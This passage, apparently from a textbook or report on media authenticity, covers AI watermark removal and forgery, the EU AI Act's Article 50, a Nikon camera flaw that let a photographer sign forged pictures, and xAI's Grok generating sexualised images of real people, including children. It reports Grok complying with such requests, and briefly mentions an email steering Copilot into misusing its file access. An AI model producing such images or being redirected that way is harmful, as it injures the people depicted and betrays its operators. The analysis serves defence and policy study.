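Attempts to remove a watermark can leave traces. When Cao and colleagues tried another team's attack on watermarked videos, the decoder read only 17 per cent of the payload bits correctly. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the attack had reversed most of the message instead of erasing it. Flipping every bit would recover about 83 per cent of it. Gowal and colleagues note that when several different SynthID payloads seem to fit a picture, somebody has often tampered with it.

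Cao and colleagues also propose checking the picture itself for signs that a watermark was removed. Their test uses an image generator to reconstruct the picture and measures how much the reconstruction differs from it. An attack tends to add small unnatural details that the generator fails to reproduce, so a large difference suggests tampering.

This test could misjudge real photographs. Hashmi and colleagues, who proposed certifying authentic pictures, treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that a picture is real. The two methods measure the difference between a picture and its reconstruction differently, so both might work on the pictures they were designed for. But a platform that used the removal test on all uploads might wrongly accuse some photographers of tampering. Attackers who know about the test could also try to avoid leaving the traces it detects.

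### Forging the mark

A forged watermark could be more damaging than a false alarm from an ordinary deepfake detector, because people have good reason to trust a positive result from SynthID. If a minister were filmed taking a bribe, for instance, an ally could add a forged watermark to the real video and invite reporters to check it on Google's website.

DeepMind's first defence is to make the mark depend on the picture. During training, it penalises the encoder for producing marks that would also work on other pictures, so copying a mark from a generated portrait to a real photograph should fail. It also adds some randomness, because an attacker who can predict what a generator will produce might work out the mark. DeepMind can leave the mark out of nearly uniform pictures, which are especially predictable.

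Gowal and colleagues also explored keeping a database of *fingerprints*, short numerical summaries of the pictures that a generator has produced. The system would attribute a picture to Google only if it carried the right mark and matched a stored fingerprint. A real photograph that a forger had marked would fail the second check, unless it happened to resemble one of the generated pictures.

The database would add costs, and as it grew, more unrelated pictures would match by chance, so the company would have to delete old records. It could then no longer confirm older generated pictures by requiring both the watermark and a stored record. The database also wouldn't help with a real photograph that somebody has edited using Google's AI, since both the watermark and the record would be genuine.

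A more ambitious approach would put a digital signature in the payload, so that anyone could check a mark but only the company could create one. Gowal and colleagues want to enable this in future, but it would require a larger payload, since common digital signatures take 512 bits and SynthID-O stores only 136. A signature also wouldn't stop someone from removing the mark.

### What Article 50 requires

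The rules on marking are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives different duties to *providers*, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one professionally. If an advertising agency uses a video generator to put a celebrity in an advertisement, the generator's maker is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Providers must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read, and make the marks detectable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a mark isn't enough if nobody can detect it. Deployers must tell people that a deepfake is artificial, using a label that viewers can see or hear without special tools, so they can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. Deployers must also label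 AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

The Act's definition of a deepfake includes people and events that don't exist but plausibly could. It would cover a realistic speech by Naomi Solberg, the invented politician from CivicBench, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

The marking duty has exceptions for standard editing, for changes that don't substantially alter the material, and for some uses authorised by law to fight crime. A provider doesn't have to mark a photograph if its software only removed red eyes or blurred faces, but does if the software inserted a person or changed what the picture means. Artists and satirists still have to disclose deepfakes in their work, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it, provided the audience can easily tell that it is art or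 satire.

Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers. In an earlier draft of the guidelines, this exclusion didn't cover people who published deepfakes that could affect matters of public interest, according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*. The July version dropped that limit, and its examples of excluded use include deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. A voter who posts a fake video of a candidate may therefore have no duty under Article 50 to label it, although other laws may apply and the provider of the AI generator must still mark the video.

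Platforms that only pass on other people's content aren't deployers either. The Commission encourages these platforms to keep the marks and help users detect them, but Article 50 doesn't require this. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as election disinformation.

National authorities enforce most of the rules. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

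### The code of practice and the December deadline

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a particular technology. In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that gives companies a practical way to comply. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that providers are to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They may also keep fingerprints or logs of what they generate.

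The two required marks complement each other because signed metadata can hold more information and is harder to forge, while a watermark survives a screenshot.

The European Commission (2026) and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code adequate. Providers that sign the code can show that they comply with Article 50 by following its measures. Other providers must show this another way, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the code, and can expect more questions from the authorities.

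A regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It gave generators released before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output, while those released on or after 2 August had to comply immediately. The delay didn't apply to deployers, who had to label deepfakes from August whichever generator they used. Providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August. From 2 December, the regulation also banned some AI tools for making sexual deepfakes, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

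### An open detector is easier to attack

The European Commission wants detection to be widely available, ideally through standard software that runs on a person's own device. A newsroom could then check confidential footage without sending it to Google, and people wouldn't have to try a separate website for every company's watermark.

But if people can run the detection software on their own devices, so can attackers. With today's watermarks, attackers could then query it in private without limit and study its decoder much more easily. Google can restrict queries only because the checks run on its servers.

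The Commission also expects marks to be robust against deliberate attacks as well as ordinary edits. A provider might therefore have to choose between a detector that is open to everyone and a mark that is hard to remove. As a compromise, the guidelines allow a provider to use its own detector until a secure standard becomes available.

It is unclear how much resistance to attack the law demands. Providers have to meet the requirements only as far as is technically feasible, and they don't have to use experimental methods. A company whose watermark fails against Cao and colleagues' attack may therefore still comply, at least until better watermarks are generally available. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide what the law requires.

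### Generators that leave no mark

Article 50 has no general exemption for open-source software. Anyone who releases a complete image generator in the EU has to make sure it marks its output, even if the software is free. But the guidelines treat a model released on its own as a component, and its developer is only encouraged to build in a mark. A company that turns the model into a product becomes a provider and has to mark the output. Someone who runs the model for purely personal purposes has neither the provider's duty to mark nor the deployer's duty to label.

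If the developer of an open generator includes a watermark, the program adds it on the user's computer. When this is a separate step at the end, as with SynthID, a user who can change the program can skip it. Developers can instead build the watermark into the model's parameters, which makes it harder to switch off. But users can change those parameters too, for instance by training the model further.

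Criminals will ignore the labelling duty. A gang that regularly makes money from cloned voices would probably count as a professional deployer, but it won't tell the accountant it calls that the chief executive's voice is cloned. Someone planning a political fake also has good reason to choose an open generator, as CivicBench assumed in making its clips.

The share of generated media that carries a mark is a poor measure of protection because deceivers can choose generators that don't mark their output. Suppose 95 per cent of generated pictures come from services that mark them. A perfect detector of those marks could identify 95 per cent of deceivers' pictures if they chose their tools at random, but none if they all chose unmarked generators, even though the overall share of marked pictures would hardly change.

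The duty is more useful for the many pictures whose makers aren't trying to deceive anyone. Even if an advertisement or a joke spreads after somebody has cropped out its caption, later viewers can still check for the mark. Platforms can label marked pictures automatically, and AI developers can use the marks to keep generated pictures out of their training data. The mark may also identify the service that made a picture, but probably not the person who used it, since the Commission says providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose.

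Marking also makes deception less convenient. A person who would have used a readily available chatbot has to find and install another generator, or learn to remove the watermark. Attackers often prefer the easiest method, so even a weak obstacle may prevent some casual fakes. It will do much less against a fraud gang or a government, which needs to find a way around marking only once and can then make as many unmarked fakes as it likes.

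Despite these benefits, the law could make unmarked fakes look more trustworthy than before if people begin to assume that every generated picture has a mark. A newsroom that finds no watermark in a video still has to ask who filmed it and whether the original file exists.

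## A Nikon camera that signed pictures it had not taken

A newsroom could answer some of its questions about a picture if the camera had signed the file when taking it. Camera makers have been adding this feature since 2023 so that photographers can show that a picture came from a camera and not an image generator. Nikon added it to one model, the Z6III, in August 2025. About a week later, a photographer showed that the camera would also sign pictures it hadn't taken, and before the end of September he had made it sign an AI-generated one.

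The forgery did not require breaking the cryptography. Nikon suspended the signing feature and revoked every certificate it had issued, but at least one widely used verification tool still accepted the forgery more than six months later.

### How a camera signs a picture

*Content credentials* are signed data attached to a file that record its origin and edits. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. For a photograph, the process works like this:

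1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the picture does.
2. It puts the hash into a record, along with statements such as which camera took the picture.
3. It signs the record with a private key stored in the camera.
4. It attaches a *certificate*, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. The authority signs the certificate with a key of its own.
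5. Later, anyone can open the file in a verifier. This software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's *trust list*.

Browsers use the same type of certificate to check websites. C2PA (2025) keeps its own trust list because it wants only approved organisations to issue certificates for cameras and editing software.

Step 3 can use a method called RSA. Say the camera's private key is 7, its public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the hash of the picture is 5. The camera calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. A verifier calculates 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If somebody edits the picture and the hash becomes 6, the signature no longer matches, and the editor can't produce a new one without the private key. With numbers this small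 anyone could find the key by trial and error, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Editing software can add to the history. If a photographer crops the picture, the software makes a new record with a new hash, includes the camera's record in it, and signs it all with its own key.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that the signed data haven't changed since, but not that the record is true. A photographer who hires actors to play rioters will still get a valid signature on the photo. C2PA acknowledges this limit, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same point about the standard's design.

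A signature may also cover only part of the file. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) altered the GPS location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. The phone had not signed the location, which the standard allows so that people can remove private details later. An approved verifier displayed the false location and gave no warning.

### From new firmware to cancelled certificates

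On 27 August, Nikon (2025) released version 2.00 of the Z6III camera's built-in software (firmware), aimed partly at news organisations. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera. Nikon said this would let them prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera.

Adam Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and set up signing on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then got the first camera to sign that picture as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the file passed the online verifier of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes credentials.

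The flaw was in the camera's multiple-exposure feature, which can blend a new exposure with a picture already on the memory card, according to Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*. The camera signed the blended result without checking where the stored picture came from, even when the new exposure added nothing visible.

Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*. By then Horshack had shown only that the camera would sign another camera's photograph. He had predicted that it would sign any digital picture, and later in September he proved it by getting the camera to sign a picture, made with Google's Gemini, of a pug flying a passenger jet. According to his account in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing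 users*, the signed version was an exact digital copy of the source image's data, not a photograph of a screen. It had an odd tint only because he hadn't yet written the software to convert the colours properly.

Nikon then emailed everyone who had registered for the service to say that it would invalidate all the certificates issued since the launch, and that the credentials on pictures signed with them could no longer serve as proof of origin. Photographers who had used the feature honestly lost their proof too. The practical harm was probably small, as Heise's *Photo news* argues, because few people were using credentials yet.

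Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

### A genuine signature on a false picture

In the RSA example, the camera calculates the signature from the picture's hash, which is 5. The signature would be the same whether that hash came from a picture taken through the lens or from a file somebody had put on the memory card. Better mathematics would not change this. The camera's software has to control which pictures reach the signing step, and the Z6III's software failed to do so.

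This is another case of the confused deputy, the problem that let a stranger use Copilot's access to company files by sending an email. The camera had the power to sign pictures, and Horshack got it to use that power on an outside picture that wasn't entitled to its signature.

Nikon's announcement says the camera doesn't attach credentials to pictures edited in the camera, but that rule evidently didn't cover the multiple-exposure feature. PetaPixel suggested that the camera could either refuse to blend unsigned pictures or never sign a blended picture. The second is probably safer, because the camera then doesn't have to judge the history of any picture on the card.

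C2PA had already listed misuse of a legitimate signing device as a threat. Its list also describes an attacker who feeds false data to the processor from behind the lens, much as a fraudster feeds fake video to a bank's face check. C2PA advises makers there to check that each signing request comes from a trusted source and contains only the expected kinds of statement. Those checks might not have caught Horshack's forgery, because the request came from the camera's own software and contained the usual statements, and only the picture was wrong.

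*Key storage* is harder for cameras than for most signing systems, because the maker has to keep the key from the camera's owner, who may be the attacker. C2PA tells makers to protect keys with special hardware where they can, and to avoid sharing one key among many users. A thief who copied a key out of a camera could sign any number of fakes on a computer until somebody noticed. Horshack never had the key, so he had to put each forgery through a real camera. Separate keys let a maker cancel one stolen key without affecting other photographers, but this didn't help Nikon, because every camera with the new firmware had the same flaw.

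C2PA certifies products and says makers must provide evidence that they meet its security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies mostly on what the makers report, and that nobody examines the product or its code. Heise proposes that C2PA's members test each other's firmware before release, even if this delays new cameras. The testers would need to try to make the camera sign pictures it should not sign, because a test of whether the Z6III produced correct signatures would have found nothing wrong.

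### Why verifiers went on accepting the forgery

When Nikon suspended the service, new cameras could no longer get certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing. Connecting a camera to Nikon's cloud would remove its certificate, but a forger could stay offline, so Nikon also had to get verifiers to reject the old certificates.

An issuer can *revoke* a certificate, declaring it unusable before its expiry date. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) lists the usual reasons, such as a stolen key or a certificate issued in error. A verifier can ask the issuer about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), or download a list of all revoked certificates.

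| Check | What the verifier finds out | Result for a picture signed through the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Whether the picture has changed since signing | Passes |
| Signature | Whether the camera's key signed the record | Passes |
| Trust list | Whether an approved authority issued the certificate | Passes if the authority is on the list |
| Revocation | Whether the issuer has cancelled the certificate | Fails, but only if the verifier checks |

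Many verifiers didn't make the last check, which was whether the certificate had been revoked. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the open-source C2PA software could check for revocation but did so only if someone changed the settings. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed it, as they should have. He asked the developers of one tool to make it the default. In November 2026 the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference* for its open-source library still listed the live check as off by default. Without it, the software relies on any revocation information in the file, and a forger has no reason to include a record that the certificate was revoked.

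Golaszewski and colleagues checked the pug picture with two approved verifiers more than six months after the revocation. Adobe's reported the signature as valid and the other, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither reported that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel reported in September that the pictures failed a forced check, which suggests it happened earlier.) The verifiers may also have used different trust lists. C2PA froze its temporary list on 1 January 2026, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* says that verifiers can still consult it alongside the official one.

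The live check is optional partly to protect privacy. A verifier that queries an issuer about one camera's certificate reveals that somebody is looking at a picture from that camera, which could matter if the picture shows police violence. The C2PA standard forbids downloaded lists, but Golaszewski and colleagues reply that such a list would avoid this problem because the issuer can't tell which entry the verifier needed.

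C2PA's alternative is to save the certificate's status in the file around the time of signing, with proof of the date, so that verifiers don't have to look it up later. This works well for a stolen key. If a thief takes a key in June, pictures provably signed in May are still trustworthy. But the Z6III had its flaw from the day the feature was released. A status saved in the first week would have correctly shown the certificate as good, even in a forged file. To get those files rejected, the issuer has to backdate the revocation to the launch, and verifiers have to look it up afterwards.

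### Proving when a camera signed

Revocation by date works only if the date is reliable, and a camera's owner can set its clock. Horshack, posting as snapsy (2025), also reported in the forum thread *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* that the Z6III treated the start time on its certificate, given in Greenwich Mean Time, as local time. In New York in summer, a certificate valid from 3 p.m. GMT should work from 11 a.m. local time, but on the camera it would not have worked until 3 p.m.

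C2PA therefore recommends a *trusted timestamp*. The signing software sends a hash to an independent service, which adds the current time and signs the result. The timestamp also keeps credentials valid after the certificate expires, because it shows that the camera signed before then. Someone can add a timestamp after signing, but only while the certificate is valid.

Without that proof, credentials can fail validation even when nobody has changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues found that a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, but American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

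An attacker may also be able to replace a timestamp, because nothing in the signed record refers to it. C2PA gives the example of a video in which a person makes a significant statement just before an important event. An attacker strips the timestamp and gets a new one after the event, so the person seems to have spoken afterwards. An honest timestamp service certifies only the current time, so replacing the timestamp can make a recording look newer but not older. C2PA suggests adding another signature that covers the original timestamp, or storing a copy somewhere that records the upload date. Golaszewski and colleagues want the standard itself to tie the timestamp to the content. They say that version 2.3, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions and that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

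They conclude that C2PA meets none of its security goals and isn't ready for journalism or legal evidence. That seems too sweeping for the simplest case, where someone without a usable key alters the signed part of a picture. The hash check catches this, and according to a summary from the team's own university, UMBC, C2PA does achieve its limited goal of making tampering evident. Their case is much stronger when a key has been revoked or misused, as the Nikon forgery shows. A newsroom could reasonably use credentials as one piece of evidence, but it would need a verifier that checks revocation.

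### Photographs of screens

Even a camera with no flaws will sign a photograph of a television screen. C2PA lists this as an attack on people's assumptions, because the camera correctly records what came through the lens but viewers wrongly conclude that the event on the screen took place in front of the camera.

Heise argues that the worry is overdone, because credentials can also show who took a picture, where and when. A photo of the US president that an unknown person took from a monitor in a village would convince nobody, but the same picture would be credible from a well-known agency photographer at the White House. This argument works well for agencies, which know their photographers. It is weaker for strangers' pictures, because C2PA credentials don't have to name a person and, as the Pixel example shows, the location may be unprotected. It also relies mainly on trust in the photographer,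 which the signature only supports.

Sony tries to solve the problem in the camera with its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which uses depth information to check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. This should stop the easiest version of the trick, although a staged scene also has depth. As of December 2026, the service covers still pictures but not video.

### Which cameras and platforms keep credentials

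Leica sold the first consumer camera with content credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. By late 2026 other camera makers had followed, Google had built credentials into the Pixel 10 Pro, and Adobe's editing programs and several image generators attached them. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that individual photographers can now get Sony's proof-of-capture service. Browsers and platforms are adding ways to read credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file still remove them.

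Platforms usually remove the record for practical reasons. They shrink and recompress pictures to save space, which changes the data, so the original hash would no longer match even if the platform kept the record. To preserve the history, the platform has to make a new record of what it did and sign it.

C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record elsewhere and use the picture to find it. An invisible watermark can carry a reference to the stored record. If there is no watermark, a service can search for a similar-looking picture, but C2PA recommends that a person review any match, because a similar picture may not be the same one. An attacker might make a fake that matches a real picture's record. But *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a reviewer has a concrete reason to investigate when a watermark and a signed history disagree. Nikon has been working with the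 news agency AFP on a watermark for its cameras since January 2024, but Heise's report on the Z6III flaw, *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, said the company had given no timetable.

For now, credentials are most useful when a photographer sends the original file straight to an editor. A bystander's video that has passed through a messaging app and two social networks will probably arrive without any, whether it is real or fake. If audiences come to expect a signature on every genuine picture, a politician caught on such a video could try to dismiss it by pointing to the missing credentials.

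## Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

Content credentials can help an editor tell whether a picture is genuine, but some pictures do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. In December 2025 and January 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images.

This was misuse, not a break-in. Grok did what its users asked, and the people it harmed were neither its users nor its operator.

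### How many images Grok made

Grok has an account on X that replies to public posts. In late December 2025, X made it easier for users to have Grok edit pictures on the network. A user needed only a picture and a few words, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Grok posted many of the edited pictures as public replies, where the person in the photograph and their followers could see them.

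The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published the best-known estimate on 22 January 2026. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account had posted in 11 days from 29 December. It classed about 65 per cent as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. In 101 of the sampled images, the sexualised person appeared to be a child, which gives an estimate of

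101 / 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000.

Sampling error alone makes any figure from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but that figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH's definition of "sexualised" was wider than most legal definitions of CSAM. CCDH also didn't examine what users had asked for, so its figures don't separate edited photographs of real people from invented characters. But CCDH left out everything people made privately in Grok's app.

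*The New York Times* counted 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. That is about 200,000 a day.

Figures like these are rare. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated intimate images are a well-documented harm, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. Researchers could count Grok's images because its account posted them publicly, but outsiders cannot sample images that apps deliver privately.

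### The restrictions and how they held

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. Free users could still make images in Grok's separate app and on its website. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned creating unlawful images into a premium service.

On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also promised to block such images in countries where they were illegal. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, welcomed the change but continued the investigation it had opened two days earlier.

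Nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and each other, telling it that the person shown had not agreed. In mid-January Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent), and in late January for 29 of 43 (67 per cent). The reporters chose the requests, so these figures don't measure how often Grok complied with users in general. But rival chatbots refused the same kind of request, so better safeguards were possible.

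Reuters also found that X had largely stopped Grok's public account from making such images, but users could still get them from Grok privately.

xAI had few people working on the problem. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year.

### A threat model that leaves out the victim

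In the NIST taxonomy, misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions. xAI's written rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the software enforced them so weakly that many users did not have to get around any restriction. Nobody stole Grok's parameters, tampered with its data or stopped it from working, so Grok could have passed a security review that covered only xAI's own assets.

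The result changes if the assets include a person's control over sexual images of themselves. The attacker may be a former partner, a classmate or a stranger. They need an account and a photograph that the victim has probably already put online, but no knowledge of the model. The victim may never have used Grok, can't change its settings, and may find out about the images after everyone else.

Limits on queries are also less useful against sexual deepfakes. They at least slow down someone copying a language model, who needs thousands of answers, but a person who wants to humiliate a colleague needs only one image.

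The operator's incentives differ too. A company loses something of its own when its model is extracted or its data leaks, but misuse of its image generator can bring in users. Vergnolle cites a *Le Monde* report from March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That is only a suspicion, but operators generally have less reason to look for harms that fall on other people, unless regulators give them one.

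The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to do this by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create for society. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. The reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. One classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

British enforcement has sometimes had a similar gap. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* notes that Ofcom had already fined a "nudification" site, which uses AI to make fake nude images of real people, for weak age checks. Such checks protect children who visit the site, but not children whose photographs are uploaded by adults.

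### Why detection and labels help so little

Viewers on X could see that Grok's account had posted an image, so they would have learned nothing new from even a perfect deepfake detector. The label that Article 50 of the AI Act requires on deepfakes would not have helped much either, because people can use an image to humiliate someone, threaten them or drive them off a social network even when nobody believes the image is real.

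Detection can still help a victim prove to an employer that an image is fake, but it doesn't stop the image from spreading.

Consent usually separates a lawful image from abuse, but a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to an edit. That person and a stalker could upload the same photograph with the same request, and a general-purpose generator couldn't distinguish between them from the picture alone. It can either refuse all sexual edits of real people or require evidence of consent from outside the picture, much as an accountant has to confirm a payment through a separate channel.

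### Controls from training to removal

| Control | What it can do | What it misses | If the model's weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Make the model worse at producing such images | Abilities the model combines from harmless material | Works until someone trains the model further |
| Refusals and output filters | Stop an image before anyone sees it | Requests and images that they misjudge | Users can remove them |
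| Account limits and identity checks | Deter some people and help trace others | Harm from a single image | No account to limit |
| App stores and search engines | Make abusive tools harder to find | Websites that people reach directly | Can restrict apps, but not copies people share |
| Hash matching | Stop known images from spreading on participating platforms | New images and other platforms | Still works |
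| Removal on request | Take down images that victims find | Private copies and images nobody reports | Still works |

*Training data* is the earliest place to intervene. In 2023, Stanford researchers confirmed more than 1,000 images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection that developers had used to train image generators. Removing such material is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that has learned about adult nudity and about children separately may be able to combine them. To prevent this, developers may have to remove adult sexual material as well.

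*Refusals and filters* apply when a user requests an image. A developer can train the model to refuse, screen the text and the uploaded photograph, and check the finished image before releasing it. The last check matters because it doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. Even a filter that caught 99 per cent of the 3 million images CCDH estimated Grok made in 11 days would have missed 30,000.

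*Account limits* are more effective when they identify users than when they only limit the number of requests. Subscribers have given the company their payment details, which may deter some from making sexual deepfakes and help police find others who do. But a paywall like the one X introduced on 9 January still lets subscribers make these images, and the company earns income from that access.

*Hash matching* uses a *perceptual hash*, which gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. The kind of fingerprint that a camera signs wouldn't match a recompressed copy. PDQ, a free method from Meta, produces 256 bits, and a common setting treats two pictures as the same if at most 31 bits differ. If the bits were random, the fingerprints of unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8, so a chance match would be about 12 standard deviations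 below the average. Real fingerprints aren't perfectly random, but mistaken matches are rare.

StopNCII.org lets adults make such a fingerprint on their own device and share only the fingerprint, not the image, with participating platforms. This works well against one picture that many people repost, but badly against a generator, because an abuser can use the same photograph to make another image whose fingerprint may be quite different.

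### When anyone can download the model

xAI could change Grok for all its users within a day because the model ran on its servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can run a copy, and nobody can recall it. No company sees the requests, and there is no account to close. Users can remove filters or retrain the model, just as they can with a watermark in an open generator.

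In 2022, Stability AI removed much of the sexual material from the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, its open image generator. Many users kept using version 1.5, which was trained on less thoroughly filtered data, so the change did not protect anyone from people who already had the older model.

Developers of open models therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. Controls that don't depend on the developer, such as hash matching and removal, mostly act after someone has made the image. Open models have benefits, including privacy and independent research, and most of their users aren't abusing anyone, but a developer can't publish a model only to those users.

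### Investigations of X and xAI

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, took appropriate steps to keep illegal images from users, and removed them quickly once it knew of them.

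*UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* explains that Ofcom judges a platform's systems and can't order it to remove individual posts. Ofcom's case against X therefore doesn't directly get a particular victim's picture taken down. Ofcom was also considering whether to investigate xAI separately, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*.

In February, Ofcom confirmed in *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI over AI-generated intimate images. It published a further update on the investigation in October.

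The European Commission opened its own case under the DSA on 26 January, and the case was still undecided in early December, according to Vergnolle. She argues the outcome will show whether the DSA can deal with more contested harms, since few people dispute that CSAM is illegal.

Other governments acted faster, but their actions had less lasting effect. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images on 16 January. In February, French police searched X's Paris offices, and Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry.

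### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned some of these tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions, one on AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and one on systems that generate CSAM. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained neither. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a ban during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

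A provider breaks the rules by offering such a system in either of two cases:

1. Making this material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second case amounts to a threat model written into law. It describes an attacker who can misuse the product and get around its safeguards in foreseeable ways, but who doesn't rebuild it. It also counts the person in the picture among the assets the provider must protect. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably make abuse less likely, and the provider must correct reported misuse. The ban doesn't apply to the images Grok made in January, but a general chatbot with safeguards as weak as Grok's were then could break it today.

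The European Union considers how a developer released a system when deciding which corrections are reasonable. The developer of an open model can't update copies on other people's computers. If someone retrains an open model to produce abusive images and offers it as an app, the ban covers the app, but the original developer may not be liable if the retraining counts as a significant modification.

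The ban also covers professional users who set out to make such material. As with the labelling duty, people acting in a purely personal capacity don't count as deployers, so the ban probably doesn't cover a teenager who uses an app on a classmate's photograph, and that case is left to criminal law.

Someone who tests these safeguards and gets a model to produce CSAM may have committed a crime. The regulation therefore allows testing where national law recognises a defence.

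The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading. This may matter more than the fine for small or anonymous operators, because they need customers to find them but may be hard to collect money from.

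Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than 6 million from the EU. Their operators had known since July when the law would take effect, though one day is too short a time to judge whether it works.

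The Commission's AI Office enforces the ban for AI built into a very large platform, as Grok is on X. Under the regulation, examination of such a system starts with the platform's own DSA risk assessment, but X left Grok out of its assessments. The AI Office can still investigate on its own initiative, and it will probably need to if platforms keep deciding for themselves what to include.

### Removal within 48 hours

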